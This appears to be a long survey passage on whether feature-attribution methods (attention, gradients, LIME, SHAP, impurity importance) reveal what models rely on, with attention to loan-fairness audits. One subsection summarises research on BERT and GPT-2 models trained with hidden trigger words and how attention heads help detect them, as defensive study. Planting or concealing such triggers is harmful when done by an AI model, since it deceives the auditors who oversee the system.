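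### Gradients and deletion as yardsticks

Nearly all the evidence against attention depends on comparing it with gradients or deletion, and neither is reliable enough to settle the matter alone. Basu and Chakraborty tested both attention and gradient scores in seven language models. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserved less of the prediction than the highest-scoring tokens did, so 50% means the score did no better than chance.

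On four English tasks, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and score had win rates below 50%, meaning the score did worse than picking words at random. Fourteen of these were gradient scores, half of the 28 gradient combinations, and four were attention scores. For these models, disagreement with gradients would therefore be weak evidence against attention. On short film reviews, attention beat gradients in all seven models, although its own win rates were only 45% to 68%.

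The result also depends on how words are removed. Deleting four fifths of a sentence leaves a fragment unlike normal text, so Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing the unwanted words with passages from other examples. When LLaMA-3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's rate instead rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. These gaps are extreme, since the median difference on the three tasks with short texts was 1.7 percentage points. For Qwen, the two methods gave 77.3% and 77.5% on the same sentence-pair task. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both rates and trusting a result more when they agree.

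Another source of error in comparisons between methods is that some tests remove more of a word's content the lower its score is. A method that gives middling scores to every word therefore leaves more of the text intact than one that selects a few words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the scores until every method is expected to keep the same amount of information. Without this correction, a difference between attention and gradients may only reflect how much text each one left in place.

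*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that a faithful score predict an intervention's effects and that training have covered the altered inputs. Gradients fail the first requirement because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while people usually want to know about whole words. Deletion tends to fail the second requirement.

An auditor who wants to test a specific word can often meet both requirements. Replacing "she" with "he" throughout a loan application changes only the words in question and produces a text much like those the model has seen. If the output changes, the model relies on those words, whatever their attention weights. If the output stays the same, the result applies only to the applications and words the auditor tried. High attention weights can help the auditor choose more words to replace, since they did better than random choice in most of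 these experiments, but a low weight is not a reason to skip a word.

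## Models trained to use a known cue, and whether reviewers find it

Neither gradients nor deletion can settle what a model relies on, so some researchers train models to rely on a known cue. They plant the cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an explanation points to it. This is closer to an audit than comparing two scores, because whenever an explanation misses the cue, an auditor who trusted the explanation would wrongly clear the model.

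The planted cue also gives researchers a known answer to check against, which human annotations cannot supply, as the review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

Most of these experiments tested costlier methods, such as gradients, LIME and SHAP. A few tested attention weights, and hardly any tested impurity importance.

### Making sure that the model uses the cue

Planting a cue that predicts the label perfectly does not guarantee that a model will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined a data set of dog and bird pictures from Adebayo and others (2020), in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these pictures could classify well from either the animal or the background alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been right, although the data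 set's creators had assumed that a correct explanation would highlight the background.

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by making the original content useless for predicting the label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then alter the inputs to match the new labels. A model that ignores the alterations has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, that limit is 50%, so a model that scores well above it must be using the cue.

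Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the real texts and labels and added artificial examples, which made each data set 20% larger. On new texts that all contained the cue, models trained with it classified at least 99.7% correctly, and models trained without it got 50%. On ordinary texts, training with the cue lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would not have exposed the models' reliance on it.

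In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured a model's reliance on a cue by adding the cue to images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, then recording how often the model switched to that class. They counted a model as reliant if this share exceeded 0.85 and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They left models between the two thresholds out of the comparison, although a loan model that uses sex only to decide borderline applications could easily fall there.

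Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, skipped training and built small neural networks by hand so that each network's logic was known exactly. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to every class's score. Softmax cancels that amount, so these inputs cannot affect the prediction and should receive no importance.

### Attention weights and the words "a" and "the"

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct planted-cue test of a built-in measure, using 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Their recurrent network, with one attention layer on top, classified over 97% of the 1,000 test reviews correctly. A network that ignored the articles would have classified about 50% correctly, give or take 1.6 percentage points.

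Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. If the attention weights had reflected what the network used, the articles' share would have been close to 100%. A reader of the heat map would have seen attention spread over descriptions of flavour and foam, with at most a slight rise at the articles.

In two further versions, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks on each version, and every network exceeded 97% accuracy. The table gives average shares, with standard deviations across the runs where available.

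| Which articles predict the label | Predictive articles, share of words | Predictive articles, share of attention | Other articles, share of words | Other articles, share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9% | 10.3% ± 2.4 | none | none |
| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 3.8% | 5.9% ± 4.0 |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 4.1% | 12.6% |

When the second half carried the information, the useless articles received slightly more attention than the useful ones. The standard deviation of 25.7 points in the middle row comes from large differences between runs. The first network trained on that version put almost all its attention on the predictive articles, but the pattern did not persist when the researchers repeated the training. An auditor normally sees only one trained network, and that first one would have seemed to show that attention works.

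The recurrent layer probably explains much of this. A neighbouring word's vector can contain information about the article, as with "waste" in the film review, so the network can use the cue without putting weight on the article's own position.

A different built-in display did much better on the same reviews. In a rationale model, one part of the network, the selector, picks a few words, and a second part, the classifier, classifies the text from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues trained two kinds of rationale model to select between 7% and 15% of the words. With one exception, which tended to pick the first few words of a review, the models selected articles almost perfectly. In the versions with useless articles, they sometimes selected those too, raising false alarms. But unlike a low attention weight, a word's absence from the display means that the classifier never saw it. The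 selector does read the whole text and could in principle pass on information through its choice of words, though Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this.

### Costlier methods and planted words

Bastings and colleagues left attention out of their comparison, citing earlier evidence against it, so their results concern only costlier methods. They planted three kinds of cue in short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not:

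- a single invented word that gives away the label
- an invented word that gives away the label only if a second invented word is also present
- two invented words whose order determines the label

The two-word cues imitate shortcuts that researchers have found in real classifiers. For example, some models ignore most of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone doesn't show whether the review is positive.

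For a one-word cue, precision is the share of texts in which the method ranks that word first. For a two-word cue, it is the average share of the cue's words that rank in the top two. The researchers also recorded how far down the ranking one must read to find the whole cue. The table shows the range of precision across the data sets, using one of the better settings of each method.

| Method | Recurrent network, one word | Recurrent network, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
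|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

(Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from an empty input to the real one.)

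The same method could be nearly perfect for one network and poor for another. Gradient times input always found the single word in the recurrent network but usually missed it in BERT. Small choices in the calculation also mattered. A gradient has one number for each dimension of a word's vector, and averaging those numbers instead of using the gradient's overall length cut precision in BERT from at least 0.87 to between 0.34 and 0.46.

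A precision of about 0.5 on a two-word cue can mean that a method finds one word and ranks the other far down. In the recurrent network for toxic comments, gradient length had a precision of 0.54 when the label depended on both words being present, and a reader had to go 26 words down the ranking on average to find the second. An auditor who stopped at the top five would have seen only one of the two words, which doesn't predict the label by itself.

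These figures show that a score's success with one cue in one network is weak evidence of how it will do with another cue or network. They don't directly measure how often attention fails, but there is no obvious reason why attention would be an exception. They also count against assuming that a score that needs less computation must be worse. The length of the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, yet on BERT it beat LIME with 3,000 altered texts for nearly every cue. Confidence in a score should depend on whether somebody has tested it on a similar model with a similar cue.

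The invented words make this an easy test because they occur nowhere else in the data and completely determine the label. A postcode that is a proxy for ethnicity would be harder to find, since it also has legitimate uses and predicts ethnicity imperfectly.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the person reading the explanation does not know which cue to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class in each task. They then tested four gradient-based methods that highlight parts of an image. These methods, too, need more computation than built-in measures.

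Their measures compare pairs of highlighted images on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over the four methods for the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Good result | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: reliant model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | high | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
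| Unknown cue: reliant and clean models' maps of an untagged image | low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm: reliant and clean models' maps of a tagged image | low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| False alarm: clean model's map of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | low | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag for someone who already suspects it and has a tagged image. They were much less effective for the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

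A highlighted tag was poor evidence that a model relied on it, because the maps for clean models highlighted the tag too, even though those models hardly react to it. On dog breeds, the plain gradient map was slightly more similar to the map of the tag alone for the clean model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). Guided backpropagation found the known tag best, but it also had the highest similarity in almost every comparison where a low value was desirable. A method that highlights any sharp edge would produce this pattern.

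Without tagged images, the maps gave no usable warning that a model relied on the tag. Three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the reliant and the clean model, but an auditor has no clean model for comparison. A map of an untagged X-ray also cannot highlight the tag.

Attention maps share this limitation, because a text without the cue has no position where the cue's weight could appear. Impurity importance does not have this limitation, at least when the cue has its own column, because its chart is the same whichever applications the auditor reads.

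Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using random labels and an artefact in the images of one class. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all the highlighting should have fallen in the altered area. SHAP, the best of five highlighting methods, put 69% of it there when the area covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when the network chose the other class because the watermark was absent. An auditor would have the same difficulty if a model refused applicants because a field was blank.

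### What reviewers noticed

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could use such explanations by asking 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They warned one group about possible deceptive cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives median ratings.

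| Explanation shown | Not told, clean model | Not told, reliant model | Told, clean model | Told, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the reliant model. The explanations made participants hesitant, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. But participants who saw influential training images were equally hesitant about the clean model. With a warning, only the group that saw concept scores rejected the reliant model. These scores came from TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates with examples, so someone had already chosen the tag or the stripes as a concept to test. The warning alone did not lower the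 reliant model's rating, which stayed at 4 among participants who saw no explanation.

Knowing the cue in advance therefore helps auditors both choose inputs that contain it and recognise it in the result. They can more easily check for prohibited attributes, which the law names, than for deceptive cues, which can be anything. Proxies fall in between, because the auditor knows the attribute but may not know which columns stand in for it.

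In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this case with a built-in measure. They trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted features, on about 14,000 loans from the lending site Prosper. They invented a gender for each borrower so that women repaid late more often, and gave some models this column. Other models received an invented university column in which women's colleges acted as a proxy for gender. Each of 350 American participants judged ten applications at a time. The model predicted timely repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

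Some participants also saw a chart in which each bar showed one of the model's weights multiplied by the applicant's value. Unlike attention weights, these bars are exact, because the model's score is the sum of these products. Participants became significantly more likely to call the model unfair when the chart showed gender, but not when it showed university. One wrote of a woman's application, "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

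In both cases, participants who saw the chart approved fewer women than those who saw only the prediction. The chart apparently gave them reasons to agree with the model, even when they noticed the bias. When the researchers then disclosed that the model favoured men and showed which colleges were associated with women, participants with the proxy chart recognised the unfairness more often and approved more women. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who received neither a chart nor a disclosure.

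These participants were crowd workers making loan decisions, and a trained auditor might recognise a women's college as a proxy for gender. But the importance bars were correct, so a more faithful score would not have helped. The participants were missing a fact about the colleges that no measure computed from the model's weights can supply.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that explanations fail when the cue is unknown. They first object to the similarity measures, whose scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a simple simulated task, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, while a perfect one scored 1.000.

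Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested how accurately it could identify which kind had produced each explanation from the remaining 60. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

The classifier scored 0.72 to 0.83 on images of flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on images of three-dimensional ones when it used heat maps made with integrated gradients. It scored 0.68 to 0.89 with influential training images and 0.57 to 0.74 with extracted concepts. It succeeded at least 98% of the time on the three-dimensional shapes even with heat maps of images that had no cue and belonged to an unaffected class. People could see no obvious sign in those maps.

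The experiment shows that a model's reliance on a cue leaves traces in its explanations. However, an auditor could not use this method to find an unknown cue, because the classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the cue it was meant to detect, and building those networks requires knowing the cue. The experiment does not show whether attention weights or impurity scores contain similar traces.

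### Trigger words in transformer models

Attention has done best in experiments on BERT models trained to obey a trigger, which is a word, phrase or character that forces a chosen answer. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared such models with clean ones on four sets of reviews. They looked for attention heads in which most words attend most strongly to one position, and checked whether that position changed to the trigger when they inserted it. Depending on the data set and type of head, this happened in 74% to 93% of the models with a trigger and in 0% to 28% of the clean ones. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) similarly found heads focused on the trigger in 90 of 95 manipulated models and in none of 94 clean ones.

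Two differences from the beer reviews may explain the better result. The trigger was a single insertion that overrode the rest of the text, while the articles in the beer reviews were common words scattered throughout. Lyu and colleagues also searched all 96 heads for at least one that reacted, so averaging could not hide a strong reaction in one head.

Inspecting these attention heads works only when the text contains the trigger, because the heads look normal without it. Lyu and colleagues' detector therefore starts by inserting 5,486 neutral words into reviews, one at a time. It keeps the words that reverse at least 90% of the model's decisions, also combines promising words into phrases, and only then examines attention. It classified 94% to 97% of models correctly, but an auditor who had found a neutral word that reverses 90% of decisions would already have strong evidence of reliance.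 A prohibited attribute that shifts scores slightly would not pass the 90% filter.

The heads that react also account for only part of the behaviour. When Lyu and colleagues disabled all of them, accuracy on texts with the trigger rose from near zero by 22 to 32 percentage points, so the models still got most of these texts wrong.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue in GPT-2, an early large language model. They put one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. Replacing the original actor's name with the "bad" actor's cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and replacing it with the "good" actor's cut accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers swapped internal activations between versions of a review with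 different names. The most important head gave more attention to the planted names than to random ones, but the researchers examined its attention only after the swaps had identified it. They warn that attention scores alone can mislead.

Averaging attention can hide a cue that individual heads or positions pick up. *SWEET* (2026) examined five language models solving mathematics problems with an irrelevant clause added. Positions where the models seemed to take up the clause, selected using another method, gave it 1.6 to 3.5 times as much attention as comparable positions. The difference was hardly present in early layers, but in four of the models the ratio peaked at about 5 to 6 in later layers.

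Repeating a cue also weakens its signal in the attention weights. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that when several documents in a model's input support the same false answer, attention spreads over them and each document's average falls. Scoring random subsets of the documents partly corrects this, because each subset contains fewer copies. Similarly, if an application reveals the applicant's sex in ten places, each mention could receive an unremarkable weight.

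A cue can also be a property of the whole text, such as its length. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients clearly marked a planted word but gave only a diffuse pattern for a length cue, so the researchers changed the input in controlled ways instead.

### The missing test for tree ensembles

Comparable experiments on random forests and boosted trees are hard to find. Simulations that test impurity importance plant a relevant feature, but they usually do not check that each trained forest relies on it. The Titanic forest comes closest, since it demonstrably used its column of random numbers and impurity importance ranked that column high. But impurity importance favours columns with many distinct values, so this test was easy. A planted cue with two values, like recorded sex, would be a harder test and more relevant to an audit.

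Adebayo and colleagues' reliance score applies directly to the toy loan tree if we treat "recorded as female" as the cue and refusal as its outcome. The tree approves 42 men, and changing their recorded sex to female turns all 42 approvals into refusals. The reliance score is therefore 1, above the threshold of 0.85, while the importance chart puts sex at 14%.

Researchers who run this test on real tables will have to check whether each model relies on the planted cue. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) found that when two features were near-duplicates, models relied mainly on one of them. A model may therefore not use a cue planted beside a similar column, and a low importance score for that cue would be correct.

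Researchers running this test will also need to count errors from the auditor's point of view. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) treats importance given to spurious or random features as one reason to distrust a forest's scores, but in this test a high score for a spurious cue that the forest uses would count as a success.

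## Correlated features and retrained models

Ordinary tables often contain columns that nearly duplicate one another, which would complicate a planted-cue test. A lender may record salary, bonus and total income, or both a postcode and the average house price there. When several columns carry much the same information, a model can predict about equally well from any of them. The columns it ends up using get the long bars on the importance chart, and retraining may produce a model that uses different ones.

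### How forests and boosted trees divide credit

A random forest tends to divide credit evenly among near-copies of a feature. It samples cases and features at random, so different copies are the best available at different splits. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, calculate that the scores of interchangeable features become closer to equal as the number of trees grows, although they did not check this on trained forests.

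When correlated features split importance evenly, each one scores lower. If an income column has 20% of a forest's importance and the bank adds four near-copies of it, each of the five columns will score roughly 4%, although the forest depends on income as much as before. An auditor who ignored features below 5% would dismiss all five.

In boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so an early choice affects later choices. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the feature chosen first keeps an advantage and accumulates credit at the expense of its near-copies. They illustrate this with two features, A and B, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of ρ. The outcome is y = A + noise. At each step, a simplified form of boosting fits a straight line to the current errors using one feature, then adds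 a fraction η of that line to the model. The first step picks A, whose slope is 1, and leaves the errors

r = y − ηA = (1 − η)A + noise

The gain from a feature at the second step is its squared covariance with these errors:

Gain from A = (1 − η)²
Gain from B = ρ²(1 − η)²

The ratio is 1/ρ², or about 1.23 at a correlation of 0.9. The algorithm therefore picks A again, and B gets no credit.

This calculation shows that a lead persists, but not that going first created it. The outcome depends on A alone, so the ratio was already 1/ρ² before the first step. Suppose instead that the outcome is the average of A and B plus noise, with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. Both features then start with a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome. After a step on A, the errors have a covariance of 0.855 with A and 0.8645 with B, so the second step picks B. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified boosting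 alternates between equally useful features. They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to threshold splits, the influence of a tree's first split on those below it, and the random choice of columns for each tree, which can give one feature an early lead by chance.

The better evidence for a first-mover advantage comes from trained models. The researchers simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. The leading feature's share of the group's importance rose steadily as they added trees to one boosted model, but it stayed flat when they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

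The leading feature's advantage is often smaller than the theory predicts. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between its splits and those of a near-copy, which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. In their trained models, the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. In the deepest trees it was already 2.2 at a correlation of 0.3, so something other than strong correlation caused most of the imbalance there.

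### Three demands that cannot all be met

If chance decides which of two near-copies leads, retraining can reverse their order. *The Attribution Impossibility* turns this observation into a theorem about three demands on a ranking of features:

- **Faithful:** if a model's score for feature j is higher than its score for feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
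- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, without ties.

The proof needs only two models from the same procedure, one that scores j above k and one that scores k above j. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then keep j above k for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put k above j, so no ranking can meet all three conditions. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer in the language Lean.

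Barring exact ties, two such models exist whenever features j and k play symmetrical roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. This is because swapping the two columns in one model gives another that is equally accurate, with the two scores swapped. Each order therefore has probability ½, so two independent training runs disagree about the order with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

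To find out how often this happens, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by SHAP. In 71 of the data sets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68%), at least three of the 20 models ranked the same correlated pair in the opposite order from the majority.

By this definition, one unstable pair makes a data set "unstable", even if both features are near the bottom of the chart, so the 68% is not the share of rankings that are unreliable. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more, which have many more pairs. In separate tests of individual pairs, 10 of 91 were unstable in the Adult census data and 168 of 435 in a set of breast tumour measurements.

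Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In 32,581 loans from the lending site Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order hardly ever changed because age contributed about three times as much. But in simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason for refusal from at least one of 25 retrained models.

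Attention weights can also change order after retraining. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked the words of test sentences by the attention they received. About 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". They call this preliminary evidence because their theory of correlated columns doesn't apply directly to positions in a text.

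### What the coin flip applies to

The theorem applies to audits for proxies. Suppose postcode is a proxy for race, is highly correlated with income, and is as important as income for predicting repayment. An auditor who objects to a model only if postcode outranks income will object after half of all training runs. Caraker and colleagues conclude that chance determines the result of an audit of a single model.

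This conclusion is secure only when the two features have equal effects. The paper reports two sets of simulations at a correlation of 0.9. With equal effects, the order reversed about 50% of the time in both sets, but the sets conflict when the effects differ. With effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order reversed 48% of the time in one set and never in the other. The theorem also covers only which feature ranks higher, so an auditor who asks whether postcode matters at all may still find that it does in every retrained model.

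Even with equal effects, the coin flip may concern which model the bank gets, and not whether the audit describes that model correctly. In a made-up example, one training run produces the first scoring rule below and another produces the second, with both features standardised:

Score 1 = 0.9 × postcode + 0.1 × income
Score 2 = 0.1 × postcode + 0.9 × income

If postcode and income have a correlation of 0.9, the two scores have a correlation of 0.93 and may predict repayment equally well. But raising the postcode value by one unit changes the first score by 0.9 and the second by only 0.1. A chart is correct if it puts postcode first for the first model or income first for the second, so two auditors who examined different models could disagree and both be right.

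Caraker and colleagues write that the audit's conclusion depends on the random seed rather than on what the model actually relies on. In this example, though, the seed changes what the model relies on. They concede elsewhere that the theorem describes the set of possible models, and that training with the same pipeline and seed gives the same ranking every time.

Instability is much more damaging to claims about a training procedure, such as "models built this way depend little on postcode". It also undermines an audit of a replica, which an auditor might train if the bank won't share its model. It also means last year's certificate may not apply after the bank retrains.

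*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) illustrates how far one model can differ from the rest. It ranks features by how much worse the best available trees become without them, first using only the single best tree and then the best 10,000. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.71 on a diabetes data set but −0.22 on a bank data set, slightly worse than chance. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best raised agreement to 0.89 and 0.64.

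A changed ranking does not always mean that the model's behaviour has changed. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) compared models of house prices and wine quality whose errors were within 15% of the lowest. In 10% to 12% of the comparisons, SHAP gave two models different top features for the same case. If those explanations were right, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not true in 76% of such comparisons for houses and 66% for wine, so many of the differences may have come from SHAP and not from the models. However, the test shifts each feature by a fixed amount, whereas SHAP compares a feature's value with others in the data, so the test and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong.

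Spieker and colleagues also shifted the features with scores near zero. On average, between 26% and 33% of them still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed tolerance. So even though different models may deserve different scores, an auditor can't assume that a low score is accurate for the deployed model. Intervening on that model checks the score directly and doesn't require retraining.

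### Removing the attribute and keeping its proxies

Correlation also lets a model use a prohibited attribute that is no longer in its data. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining. Lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes, which largely reveal a person's race in a segregated city.

A single feature may reveal an attribute, as a first name usually reveals sex. In other cases a combination of features reveals it, such as a person's browsing history, an example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), by Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, follows earlier research in calling these simple and complex proxies. Sharma writes that many lenders screen for them by combining judgement with a check of each feature's correlation with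 the attribute, and that they keep green, yellow and red lists of features.

A correlation can miss a feature that identifies only a few people. Attendance at a women's college reveals an applicant's sex, but most applicants did not attend one. Sharma's test therefore uses the value or range of a feature in which the group is most concentrated. It also adjusts for group size by requiring that value or range to multiply the odds of membership by the same factor for every group. If a lender instead flagged a feature only when some value made membership at least 95% likely, that value would have to multiply the odds by 19 for a group that makes up half of all applicants, and by about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. The lender's rule would hardly ever flag a proxy for a small minority.

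All these checks examine one feature at a time, and a model can spread its use of an attribute over many features. In a made-up example, a lender deletes the column for sex but keeps ten yes-or-no fields about shopping habits. We code the answers as +1 and −1. For each field, 70% of women have +1 and 70% of men have −1, independently of their other answers. Half of the applicants are women. Income has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and men and women have the same incomes. The model computes

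score = income − 0.2 × (sum of the ten fields)

and approves applicants with a score above zero. It approves about 76% of men and 24% of women.

No single field would attract much attention. Each one predicts an applicant's sex correctly 70% of the time and multiplies the odds by only 2.3, although a majority vote of all ten is right about 90% of the time. For the importance chart, we use the index that Borgonovo and colleagues describe, which is half the average squared change in the output when a feature's value is replaced at random. In this model, the index equals the squared weight times the feature's variance. This gives 1 for income and 0.2² = 0.04 for each field. Rescaled to sum to 100%, income scores 71% and each field scores 2.9%, so an auditor with a 5% threshold would clear all ten fields.

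A definition of proxy use that covers parts of a model avoids this mistake. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) look for any component of a model that both correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the output. The sum of the ten fields is such a component. It influences the output, and its correlation with sex is 0.81, compared with 0.4 for any one field. Yeom and colleagues show that a standard optimisation method can find such components efficiently in linear regression. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy use similarly for machine-learning models more generally, and leaves people to judge which uses are inappropriate.

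### Measuring indirect influence

Adler and colleagues developed a way to measure an attribute's influence through all the other columns without retraining the model. They alter those columns as little as possible, until nobody could predict the attribute from them, then run the model on the altered data. The drop in accuracy is the attribute's indirect influence:

Indirect influence = accuracy on original data − accuracy on altered data

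For a numerical column, the method moves each group's distribution to a common one. Suppose the 30th percentile of years in a job is 4 for women and 8 for men. A woman and a man at those percentiles would both get a value of 6. Each person keeps their rank within their own group, so the column retains much of its other information. Deleting both race and postcode, by contrast, would also remove any information about repayment in the postcode that is unrelated to race.

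When a model is inaccurate to begin with, accuracy is a noisy measure. On the German Credit data, the resulting rankings were close to arbitrary. The researchers then counted how many of the model's original decisions stayed the same, correct or not, and obtained much clearer rankings.

A test of the indirect method used 6,000 artificial cases in which column B was twice column A and column C was minus A. A decision tree trained on these data used only A. Randomising B or C alone changed none of the tree's decisions, so by this direct test neither column had any influence. When the indirect method was applied to either column, the tree kept only 53% of its decisions, about what guessing would give.

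Both results are correct. The tree does not rely on B, but the information in B reaches the output through A.

The difference also appeared in the Adult data. When the researchers randomised only the recorded sex or race, virtually all the decisions of a decision tree that predicts income stayed the same. When they also removed the information about sex from the other columns, 87% stayed the same, and for race 92% did. Any attribute associated with a good predictor will have some indirect influence, so these figures do not show that the tree uses columns such as marital status because of what they reveal about sex. Whether such influence is acceptable is partly a legal question.

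The method can also miss a complex proxy because it alters one column at a time. It would work in the shopping example because each field would become +1 for half the men and half the women, and the average scores would no longer differ. But suppose two fields always agree for women and always differ for men, while each field on its own is evenly split in both sexes. Neither column needs adjustment, so the method changes nothing, although the pair reveals every applicant's sex. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the method removes all influence.

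### Scoring groups and averaging over models

Scoring related features together is a simpler remedy for diluted importance. In the shopping example, an auditor could replace all ten fields at once with those of another applicant chosen at random. The group's importance is then 0.2² times the variance of the sum:

0.04 × (10 + 90 × 0.16) = 0.976

The 10 comes from the fields' own variances, and the second term comes from the 90 ordered pairs, each with a covariance of 0.16. The ten fields together are therefore almost as important as income, which scores 1. Adding their separate scores gives only 0.4 because that sum leaves out the covariances.

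Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting one total for each group of correlated features and describing the features within it as interchangeable. Their workflow groups features whose correlation with each other exceeds 0.5. The shopping fields have correlations of only 0.16 with each other, so that rule would leave them separate. An auditor looking for proxies should group features by how well they jointly predict the prohibited attribute, for example by training a second model to predict sex from them.

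The other remedy is to train many models and average their scores. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models instead of using one reduced the share of reversals between related features from 18.7% to 3.7%. On the breast tumour data, a more elaborate version that selects diverse models raised the average rank correlation between repeated rankings from 0.376 to 0.925. In the first-mover simulations, Caraker and colleagues found that changing only the random seed made rankings as stable as selecting diverse models did.

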